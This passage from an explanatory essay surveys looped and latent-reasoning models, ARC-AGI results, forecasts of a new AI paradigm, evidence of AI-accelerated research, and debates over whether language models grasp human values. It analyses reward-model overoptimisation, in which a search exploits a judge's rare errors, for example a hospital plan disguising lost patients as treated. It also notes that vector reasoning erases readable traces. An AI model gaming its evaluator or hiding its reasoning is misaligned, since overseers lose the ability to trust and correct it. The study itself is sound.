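In a second experiment, the models learned to follow longer chains in a smaller network of 200 entities. Models trained on chains of up to 12 facts, with at most eight loops, could follow chains of up to 19 facts when they ran more loops at test time. But too many loops made the answers worse, a problem researchers call overthinking. With more loops, the model's confidence in the correct answer rose and then fell.

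This is good evidence that sharing weights across depth can help a model combine facts in ways it has not practised. But the experiment was far from ordinary language use. Every entity was a single token, every question had the same form, and the models trained for thousands of passes over a small data set. The models also could not write anything down. An ordinary model can easily get around the difficulty by writing "John Lennon", so the result matters most for answers given without written reasoning.

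### How looped language models perform

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, weighted heavily toward code and mathematics. On most general tests, it did about as well as the Allen Institute for AI's first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters. It did much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, solving 42.1% compared with OLMo's 7.3% when the models wrote out their reasoning and the marking was lenient.

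Geiping and colleagues trained a version with a single pass through the core to separate the effect of looping from that of the data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped version solved 10.2% of the GSM8K problems and the single-pass version solved 2.2%. The gap was smaller on science questions that mostly require recall, where the looped version scored 80.6% and the single-pass version 73.2%. Both versions had the same data and number of parameters, but the looped one used far more computation, and the experiment can't show whether a larger ordinary model would have used that computation better.

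Huginn compares less well with a later OLMo model. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training a transformer with 32 billion parameters. Over Huginn's 800 billion training tokens, that comes to roughly the computation used to train OLMo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 scored 66.2% on GSM8K. On the knowledge test MMLU, it scored 60.6% and Huginn scored 31.4%. But OLMo 2 had more carefully selected data, and Huginn's developers never lowered the learning rate at the end of training, which usually improves the final model. These differences make the comparison weak evidence against looping, but it still shows that the favourable comparisons prove little.

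Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities trained Ouro on much more text, 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and training ended with four loops. The table compares the Ouro versions that had no further reasoning training with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion |
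| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro performed nearly as well as models about three times its size. Its mathematics scores are the most impressive, but they are also the weakest evidence for loops, because Ouro's later training stages concentrated on mathematics, code and worked solutions. After reasoning training, the advantage in mathematics became less consistent. On a 2025 competition, the larger Ouro solved 50.3% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 66.7% for Qwen3 8B. On a collection of olympiad problems, Ouro was slightly ahead, at 76.4% to 75.3%.

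Zhu and colleagues also ran small experiments to test what looping improves. With or without loops, models stored about 2 bits of biographical fact per parameter, which would come to about 350 megabytes for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. But looping helped with nested arithmetic problems that the model had to answer in one go. On expressions with up to 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer model scored 34.8%, while a three-layer block looped four times scored 92.2% with the same amount of computation. A six-layer block looped twice scored only 35.1%, so the gain depended heavily on how the computation was split between layers and loops.

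This fits the results for Huginn, which improved by 11 points on a set of science questions when the prompt included a relevant fact. It also suggests using a looped model for reasoning and getting the facts from search or documents. Nobody has yet shown that this works better than an ordinary model with the same tools.

### Comparisons at equal computation

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues that Ouro 2.6B, which uses four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. Ouro still does well by that standard. It scored 74.6 on MMLU and 55.7 on MMLU-Pro, while Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 72.1 and 49.2, though the two models were trained on different data. The paper also suggests comparing Huginn with a model of 112 billion parameters, which is too demanding because Huginn repeats only about 1.5 billion of its parameters.

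Looped and ordinary models are hard to compare at equal computation, because matching them on the computation used to answer a question can leave them unequal in training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary model of 3.9 billion parameters, which uses as much computation to answer a question as the looped model does with three loops. But the looped model always trains with four loops, so it received about 1.4 times as much training computation as the larger model, and about four times as much as an ordinary model of its own size.

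The cleanest result so far comes from *Truncate or Not?* (2026), which chose the best model size and amount of data for each design at three training budgets. Models that looped twice came within 0.008 of the ordinary models' loss with 27–32% fewer parameters. At the largest budget, the difference in loss was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, and a looped model trained on 8% more tokens had a lower loss than the ordinary model. Looping does seem to reduce the number of parameters needed, but these experiments showed no reduction in training computation. The largest budget was only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, thousands of times less than Huginn's.

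*Loop the Loopies!* tested looping at a larger scale and found that adding parameters usually helps more than adding loops for the same amount of computation. But it also reports that, with an improved recipe, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 30 billion. If other teams reproduce that result, it would be the strongest evidence to date for looping in language models.

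### What Coconut's vectors contribute

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2. They started with ordinary written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors one at a time, beginning with the first. The table shows the results on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic test they designed. A ProsQA problem lists statements about invented categories, such as "lempus" and "sterpus", and the model has to find a chain of statements that links a named individual to one of two categories.

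| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same schedule, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same schedule, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answers only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the model's success on ProsQA to a kind of parallel search. When they made the model continue in words after its first vector, it spread its probability over several branches, with only 0.33 on the most likely one. When they did the same after the second vector, it put 0.87 on a category in a different branch. A written chain of thought would probably have followed the branch that was most likely at first.

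The vectors may well behave like this, but most of the improvement came from the schedule that gradually removed the written steps. A model with identical pause tokens in place of those steps did almost as well, and so did a model with nothing in their place.

On GSM8K, the vectors did help, since Coconut beat the pause tokens by 10 points. It also produced about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written chain of thought. But it was less accurate than written chain of thought, and when Hao and colleagues left out the gradual schedule, its accuracy fell to 14.4%, below that of a model with no reasoning. Coconut still had to learn from human-readable solutions before it could reason with vectors.

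Later work has tried to use those solutions more directly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a method that trains a model's vectors to match the internal state of a model that writes out its reasoning. The paper studies both methods in models with up to 4 billion parameters, which is still small. Replacing words with vectors also removes the readable record of how a model reached its answer.

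### Two tiny models and a family of puzzles

The most striking claims for reasoning in loops come from models with less than a fiftieth of the parameters of Ouro or Huginn. Their developers tested these small models on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the model must apply that rule to a new grid. The benchmark's first version dates from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses harder rules.

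*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025) introduced HRM, a model with 27 million parameters. It has two small networks, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, a design loosely inspired by the brain. HRM learned from about 1,000 tasks, without pretraining on text, and reportedly solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in its test.

The ARC Prize Foundation then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. It scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the results. The foundation also changed parts of the model to see which ones mattered, and published the findings in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025):

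- Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference.
- An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its previous attempt, produced much of the gain, especially when the model also used it during training.
- Training on other puzzles helped little. Most of the performance came from learning the particular tasks in the test.
- Altered copies of the training puzzles were essential, although 300 per puzzle were enough and the original work had used 1,000.

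HRM trains on the example pairs that accompany each test puzzle, but not on the answer it has to give. ARC's rules allow this, and a person also studies the examples before answering. But training this way fits HRM's weights to a known list of puzzles, so developers have to retrain it for a new list.

The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, supports the foundation's conclusion about which parts matter. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. It stores the puzzle x, its current answer y and its working notes z as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, the network updates z several times using x, y and z, then updates y using y and z. TRM has about a quarter of HRM's parameters but scored higher, with 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

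Loops account for only part of that score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) traces much of it to a procedure that runs the model on many altered copies of a puzzle and takes a majority vote. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that CompressARC, which trains a separate 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle, with no other data, solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
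|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, on hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, May 2025 | Not disclosed | 53% | 3% |
| Grok-4 with an evolutionary search over written instructions | Not disclosed | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The o3 scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which notes that scores below 5% on that benchmark are generally not meaningful. TRM's 8% is above that threshold and was a real achievement for such a small model, since well-known language models had scored close to zero a few months earlier. But the Grok-4 scores, listed in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), date from September 2025, so a system built on a language model was already well ahead a month before the TRM paper. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's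 page on that model. The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

TRM performs remarkably well for its size, and it shows that repeated refinement can replace many parameters when the task is narrow. However, it can't read a sentence or write a program, and it needs a separately trained copy to solve mazes. Its success is little evidence of whether one set of weights could learn many different jobs from varied data. Results from language models call for similar caution. Claude Opus 5 nearly completed ARC-AGI-1 but scored only about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, so mastering grid puzzles did not teach it to work out unfamiliar games.

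### Training, stopping and memory

Coconut can't train on a whole written solution in a single pass, as a standard transformer can. It runs one pass for each vector in turn, then one for the remaining text, so a solution with six vectors takes seven passes. Looped transformers process all tokens in parallel but must run the loops one after another. To save memory and computation, Geiping and colleagues updated the weights using only the last eight loops of each run.

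Loops can also make training unstable, because the same weights act repeatedly on their own output. Huginn's first training run stalled when the vectors for all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned not to use the previous loop's result, so 32 loops worked no better than one. The third run, with a changed design and a much lower learning rate, succeeded. Zhu and colleagues started training Ouro with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in the loss, and reduced the number to four.

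Running a trained model for more loops doesn't reliably improve its answers, so users can't count on extra loops to solve harder problems. Ouro 1.4B's score on MMLU rises from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, then slips to 64% with eight. The larger reasoning version's score on the 2025 mathematics competition falls from 50% with four loops to 24% with eight.

The software therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Huginn can stop when another loop barely changes its prediction. In Kohli and colleagues' own experiments, this rule often stopped the model too early, when its prediction was stable but still uncertain, so they also required the model to be confident. Ouro has a small extra network that estimates whether another loop is worthwhile. With an average of 2.5 loops, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU, close to its result with all four loops.

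Attention normally stores new keys and values for every token at each loop. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), both this storage and the delay before each token grow in proportion to the number of loops. A 64-layer transformer that needs 262 gigabytes for a million tokens would need over a terabyte with four loops. While writing an answer, Ouro can discard all but the last loop's keys and values with almost no drop in its GSM8K score, but doing the same while reading the prompt lowers the score by more than 10 points.

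Reinforcement learning has proved difficult too. Zhu and colleagues tried RLVR on Ouro and got no significant improvement. The fast software for generating practice answers assumes a fixed number of layers, which conflicts with a model that can stop early. They solved that problem by fixing the number of loops at four, but still saw no gain. They suspect that the models were too small to benefit after extensive training on worked solutions. If so, larger looped models may do better, but none is publicly known to have gone through reinforcement learning on the scale that produced the leading reasoning models.

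## If a new paradigm is needed, how soon could it arrive?

Looped and hybrid models improve parts of the transformer, but none has clearly overtaken it. Even if language models can't reach general intelligence, it is decades away only if a replacement would take decades to find and develop. People who think language models can't reach it often conclude that it must be decades away. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted the current route, but that doesn't show how long another would take.

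### How likely is it that a shift is needed?

In a 2022 debate with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, Gary Marcus gave a 90% probability that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% probability that symbol manipulation will have to play a part (*Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*). Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%.

These figures depend on what counts as a shift. Marcus would count a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside a memory that stores and retrieves symbolic statements. If current models with tools qualify, he was right that a shift was needed, but it took only a few years.

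He also said a "GPT-10" would prove him wrong if it differed from GPT-3 only in size yet could read novels, watch films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Developers never ran that test, because they also added reinforcement learning and tools. Progress since 2022 therefore doesn't clearly refute his 90% estimate.

### Dating the next discovery from the last ones

Alexander returned to the subject in May 2026 with *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in which he accepts for the sake of argument that language models will fall short. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, where the time a new paradigm takes depends on how far back it branches off. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Alexander thinks general intelligence will very likely use neural networks and probably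 deep learning, since the brain is a neural network. LeCun also thinks the first general systems may stay within deep learning, which puts LeCun's branch point after 2010.

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures match a formula in which the probability of waiting more than s further years is t/(t + s). This probability is 0.75 when s = t/3, which gives a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years. The table extends his figures using the same formula.

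| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander emphasises the early end of the range, but the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer is more than 27 years away. The formula also only estimates when the next advance of a given size will arrive, and that may not be the advance general intelligence needs. The argument is therefore strong against anyone who is confident that a new paradigm is far off, but much weaker as a forecast. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems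 will increasingly help them.

A new design would also take time to develop. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which could be faster now that the laboratories have the processors. Expecting a shorter delay is probably too optimistic, since Gundlach and colleagues suspect that another architecture could need years of work on how to train it well.

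Finally, Alexander argues that laboratories have little incentive to risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, then progress at about the old rate. That assumes one of those proposals works. A rich laboratory could test JEPAs or a memory like that of Titans at full scale within months, but if a new idea is needed, funding can't guarantee that anyone will find it.

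### Byrnes's sudden shift

Steven Byrnes, who expects language models to fail his sealed-box test however long they run, agrees that a new paradigm could come fairly soon but thinks it would break sharply with existing trends. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards the cortex as a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet found.

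Byrnes puts the computation used to train GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and guesses that a system built on this core could learn from scratch with a thousandth of that. Ten H100 processors, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in about 23 days at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one. Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first results that look relevant to general intelligence and a system far beyond human ability. That research might take from no time at all to two years. He says this will happen in "probably 5 to 25 years" but adds that nobody knows.

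He thinks the gap is so short because most of the difficulty comes earlier. Without the head start that language models get from imitation, a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Once it could reach human-level understanding, more training would take it further. Until then it would attract little attention, because language models would be better at everything people wanted done.

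The cortex shows that some physical system can learn in ways that current models can't, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. The human genome contains about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the code that defines a transformer fits on a few pages. One respondent to Byrnes, who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that the missing parts are elsewhere in the brain. If so, general intelligence might be a language model with additions.

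### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes claims that a much better learning algorithm could be simple and still undiscovered, even though it would be worth a fortune. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profit is so large. He cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier, but nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for those. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It supports his claim, but it also suggests that the algorithm could remain undiscovered for decades more.

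Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from Byrnes's premises. This reader sees no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years if language models fail, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. The reader thinks people expect general intelligence soon only because language models have succeeded.

The best reply is that experiments are getting cheaper. In 2025, a commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many more groups will be able to test ideas at that scale, which earlier neuroscientists could not. Even so, the commenter would put the chance of a breakthrough within ten years at no more than about 25% on these grounds alone. Alexander's formula gives a 38% chance of an advance as big as deep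 learning over the same period.

Other readers point out that several architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, match transformers without substantially exceeding them. This could mean that data and scale limit performance and that no much better algorithm exists. But nearly all of those models learn to predict the next token of similar text, so their shared training method may be what limits them. Their similar performance is good evidence that replacing attention won't transform AI, but it tells us little about systems that learn in another way.

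### Would early versions be weak and visible?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a far more efficient paradigm may exist but argues that it would arrive less suddenly than the post claims, because somebody will have a worse version before anyone has the complete algorithm. Developers could combine that version with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make it useful earlier. They would also run it on the largest clusters available. The commenter therefore expects a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor.

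AlphaZero fits this better than Byrnes suggests. The commenter estimates that going from the level of a skilled Go player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. But if Byrnes is right about efficiency, even 300 times as much computation would be less than a third of what was used to train GPT-4, and a large laboratory could supply that at once.

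Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took years to remove, and he can't think of one. The commenter suggests the algorithm's efficiency, which might start a thousand times worse than the brain's and improve slowly. Gradual improvement seems more likely, because other learning methods have developed that way. Language models also rest on ideas that would fit in a short guide, yet they took years of work. Byrnes thinks much of that work was specific to systems that need huge amounts of data and computation, so this history doesn't rule out his scenario.

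### Could current models find their successor?

Both forecasts would change if language models could do the searching for a new paradigm. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools, like programming libraries and search engines. The automated searches so far mostly support his view, though they have been small.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that looks for better forms of linear attention. One part proposes a design and writes its code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result to guide the next proposal. The system can also look up ideas from about 100 research papers. It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, the starting point. About 150 went on to tests at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the existing designs in the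 comparison.

The five best designs were then trained at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The top design averaged 52.0 across 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba-2. On six tests not used in the search, the five designs beat DeltaNet by only 0.3 points on average. They also used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory and trained 18–32% more slowly. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each idea, and it rated only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs as original.

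Meta's newer system has tested designs with up to 3 billion parameters. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the system's designs, an improved transformer and a transformer–Mamba hybrid, beat Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and 3.8% in accuracy at 1 billion parameters. Both systems therefore automate the search for better components, and that search alone could not produce a paradigm shift.

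*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests something closer to what a paradigm shift would need, because it asks agents to improve how a model learns. Each agent gets four hours to write code for a research project that already has a working training algorithm. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result is 1.0, the average was 0.166 and the best system scored 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning method unchanged. Agents scored higher with more reasoning effort, mainly because it made them more willing to change the algorithm, so caution may explain some of the low scores.

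### Is AI research already speeding up?

The laboratories' own measures suggest faster change. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code by June 2026 and that human code review had become the bottleneck (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. In a test summarised by gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next research step beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

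None of this directly measures how much faster AI is improving. If half of a research project went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole project would go only 1.85 times as fast. Staff surveys are also unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training computation was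 not the cause. Users of the best internal model, however, thought it made them around 12 times as productive.

There are good reasons to doubt that this acceleration is as large as it looks or will last. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the evidence of acceleration convincing but grants that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found Claude Opus 4.6 within the range expected from METR's existing trend. Outsiders can't settle the matter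 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A new learning algorithm would be such a contribution. For now, models are more likely to shorten the search for a new paradigm by helping researchers test ideas faster than to find one themselves.

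## Do models pretrained on human text start with an understanding of human values?

A successor to today's language models might learn mostly from its own experience, and some safety researchers would count that as a loss. Models pretrained on human text can often tell which actions people would approve of before anyone has trained them to behave well. How much this helps depends on what "understanding human values" means, because people use the phrase for three claims that can come apart:

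- Prediction: the model can tell how people would judge an action.
- Usability: developers can get those judgements out of the model in a form that training can use, such as a score.
- Guidance: the judgements determine what the model does.

A skilled fraudster predicts other people's moral reactions very well, but wouldn't report them honestly if asked and doesn't act on them.

### The burning building

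The older worry was that human values are too complicated to write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates it with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the risks of advanced AI long before language models worked well.

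In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so you tell it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition rules out one way of moving her away from the building and leaves countless others. You also want her unburned and not traumatised, and you would rather the family dog survived, though you would accept its death to save her. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

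In a note added in May 2024, he says the essay is about how much information has to get into an AI's preferences. He denies that it predicted a superintelligence would have trouble understanding people.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepts that they never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, but he disputes their claim that "value identification" would be hard. Value identification is the task of specifying a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is.

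As evidence that they thought so, he cites a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

By 2023, GPT-4 could judge a described outcome nearly as well as an average person. Barnett stresses that this goes beyond passive understanding, because a model that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, so he expected later models that also handled images to serve as an adequate "human value function". He claimed that GPT-4 could predict human judgements and that people could use those predictions, but he said explicitly that he was not claiming it cared about human values.

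### The reply from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and had expected only the preferences to be hard to get right. In his view, better prediction does almost nothing to solve that problem. The complexity of values still matters, he argues, because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one.

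Soares also objected to the function itself, arguing that knowing you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre doesn't tell you which futures are worth pursuing with all the power of a superintelligence. He thinks ordinary people can't specify those futures directly either, so matching human understanding isn't enough. He considers this a smaller part of the problem than aiming an AI at any chosen goal.

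Barnett replied that the difficulty of making an AI care doesn't rebut a narrower point about specification. He also asked Soares to name a kind of moral judgement that people can make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 wouldn't invent the idea of pointing a superintelligence at human values indirectly, for example at what people would want after much more thought. This prediction mostly tests originality and, as Soares acknowledged, only tangentially tests the ability in dispute.

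Another critic remarked that a very short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, which nobody would consider progress on alignment. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the stranger would be slow and know little about the situation, while developers can build a language model into a system and have it assess every step. But it shows that access to a competent judge is useful only if something makes the system follow the judge's verdicts.

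Some of the dispute is about what "human values" means. It can mean what people say when asked, or what they would conclude after ideal reflection, and GPT-4 closely approximates only what people say. That may be enough for an AI that books travel or manages a warehouse. MIRI is concerned with a system powerful enough to remake the world, where small errors in the values it pursues could matter enormously.

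A year later, Barnett still held his view but regretted his wording. He restated his point in terms of behavior, saying that theorists around 2015 feared systems that would follow a flawed instruction to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This claim is stronger than the original because it concerns guidance as well as usability. It seems right about ordinary use, and the stories about brooms and genies now look like a poor description of how these systems fail. But it doesn't settle whether a much more powerful system would also do what the user meant.

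There is also an argument that better understanding might not help at all, because a model that knows more about the world needs less extra information to represent any goal, including bad ones. Suppose training favours simpler goals, with each extra bit of description halving a goal's chances. If human values take 100 bits to specify and "get high ratings from people" takes 90, the ratings goal is favoured by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one. If a better model cuts the figures to 30 and 20 bits, the odds stay the same. Nobody knows how to measure description lengths in a real network, and training doesn't simply count bits, so it doesn't follow that training favours bad goals over good ones. Still, making human values easier to represent isn't enough unless they become easier relative to the alternatives.

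### A good judge and a powerful search

To illustrate Soares's worry about what is "robustly" worth pursuing, suppose a hospital wants to shorten its waiting list. One system generates plans, a language model scores each from 0 to 100 by human standards, and the hospital carries out the plan with the highest score. On ordinary plans, the model's scores are close to those of a careful panel of people, and none gets more than 90. But the model mistakenly gives a score of 99 to one plan in 100,000. Such a plan might shorten the list by classifying patients as untraceable, worded so that this looks like successful treatment.

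If one plan in 100,000 is bad, a developer who checks 1,000 random plans has only a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. But a search over n plans will choose a bad one if it finds any, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a plan that fools the model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. The example doesn't require the model to lie or the search system to be hostile, and a human judge with rare blind spots would fail in the same way. Real search can be worse than random sampling because it keeps changing promising plans to raise their scores, which may lead it to the judge's errors.

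Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured something similar at OpenAI in 2022. They treated one large scoring model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As n grew, true quality rose at first, then levelled off or fell. It roughly followed the formula

quality = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

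where α and β depend on the small model. Quality peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and beyond that point more search makes the chosen answer worse. Larger scoring models were harder to exploit, which is some comfort.

Developers can also search less aggressively. If the hospital picked at random from the top-scoring 1% of plans, only 0.1% of that group would be bad, however many plans the system had generated. But the hospital would usually miss the best legitimate plan, and a 0.1% risk is still too high if the bad plans are catastrophic. Adding a second judge helps if it makes different errors. If it overrated only one in 100 of the plans that the first judge overrates, the system would have to search about 100 times as many plans to create the same danger. But two language models pretrained on much the same text probably share more than one in 100 of their errors.

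So Barnett's value function could be adequate for reviewing plans that people or language models would normally write, but still be unsafe as the objective of a powerful search. LeCun recommends planning by search, so his proposal would need an unusually reliable way to evaluate plans.

### How well models predict moral judgements

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. The scenarios came from earlier research, so the model may have seen some of them in training. In a 2025 study, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues used 50 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's.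 These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to participants, so a system trained to seem good could score well even if its advice was wrong.

Agreement is lower on messier cases. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum's verdicts. Developers who used one of these models as a value function would therefore get different values depending on which model they chose.

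Wording also affects the answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas, and varied whether the question asked about taking an action or refraining from it. A consistent judge would switch between "yes" and "no" when the wording changed. Most of the models leaned toward "no" under both wordings, so their advice changed with the phrasing. They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases mainly to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. If that is correct, post-training can damage moral judgement as well as improve it. A search could also exploit biases this regular.

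The judgements are also culturally skewed. In 2023, Atari and colleagues asked GPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. More recently, Jin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on trolley problems, which ask whom to save when somebody must die. The models' agreement with a collection of 40 million human choices varied considerably between languages. A model may know what people in Jakarta think and still answer like an American by default, so the problem is partly one of eliciting the right knowledge. But in practice, "human values" means the values of the people who wrote most of the text and chose the post-training data.

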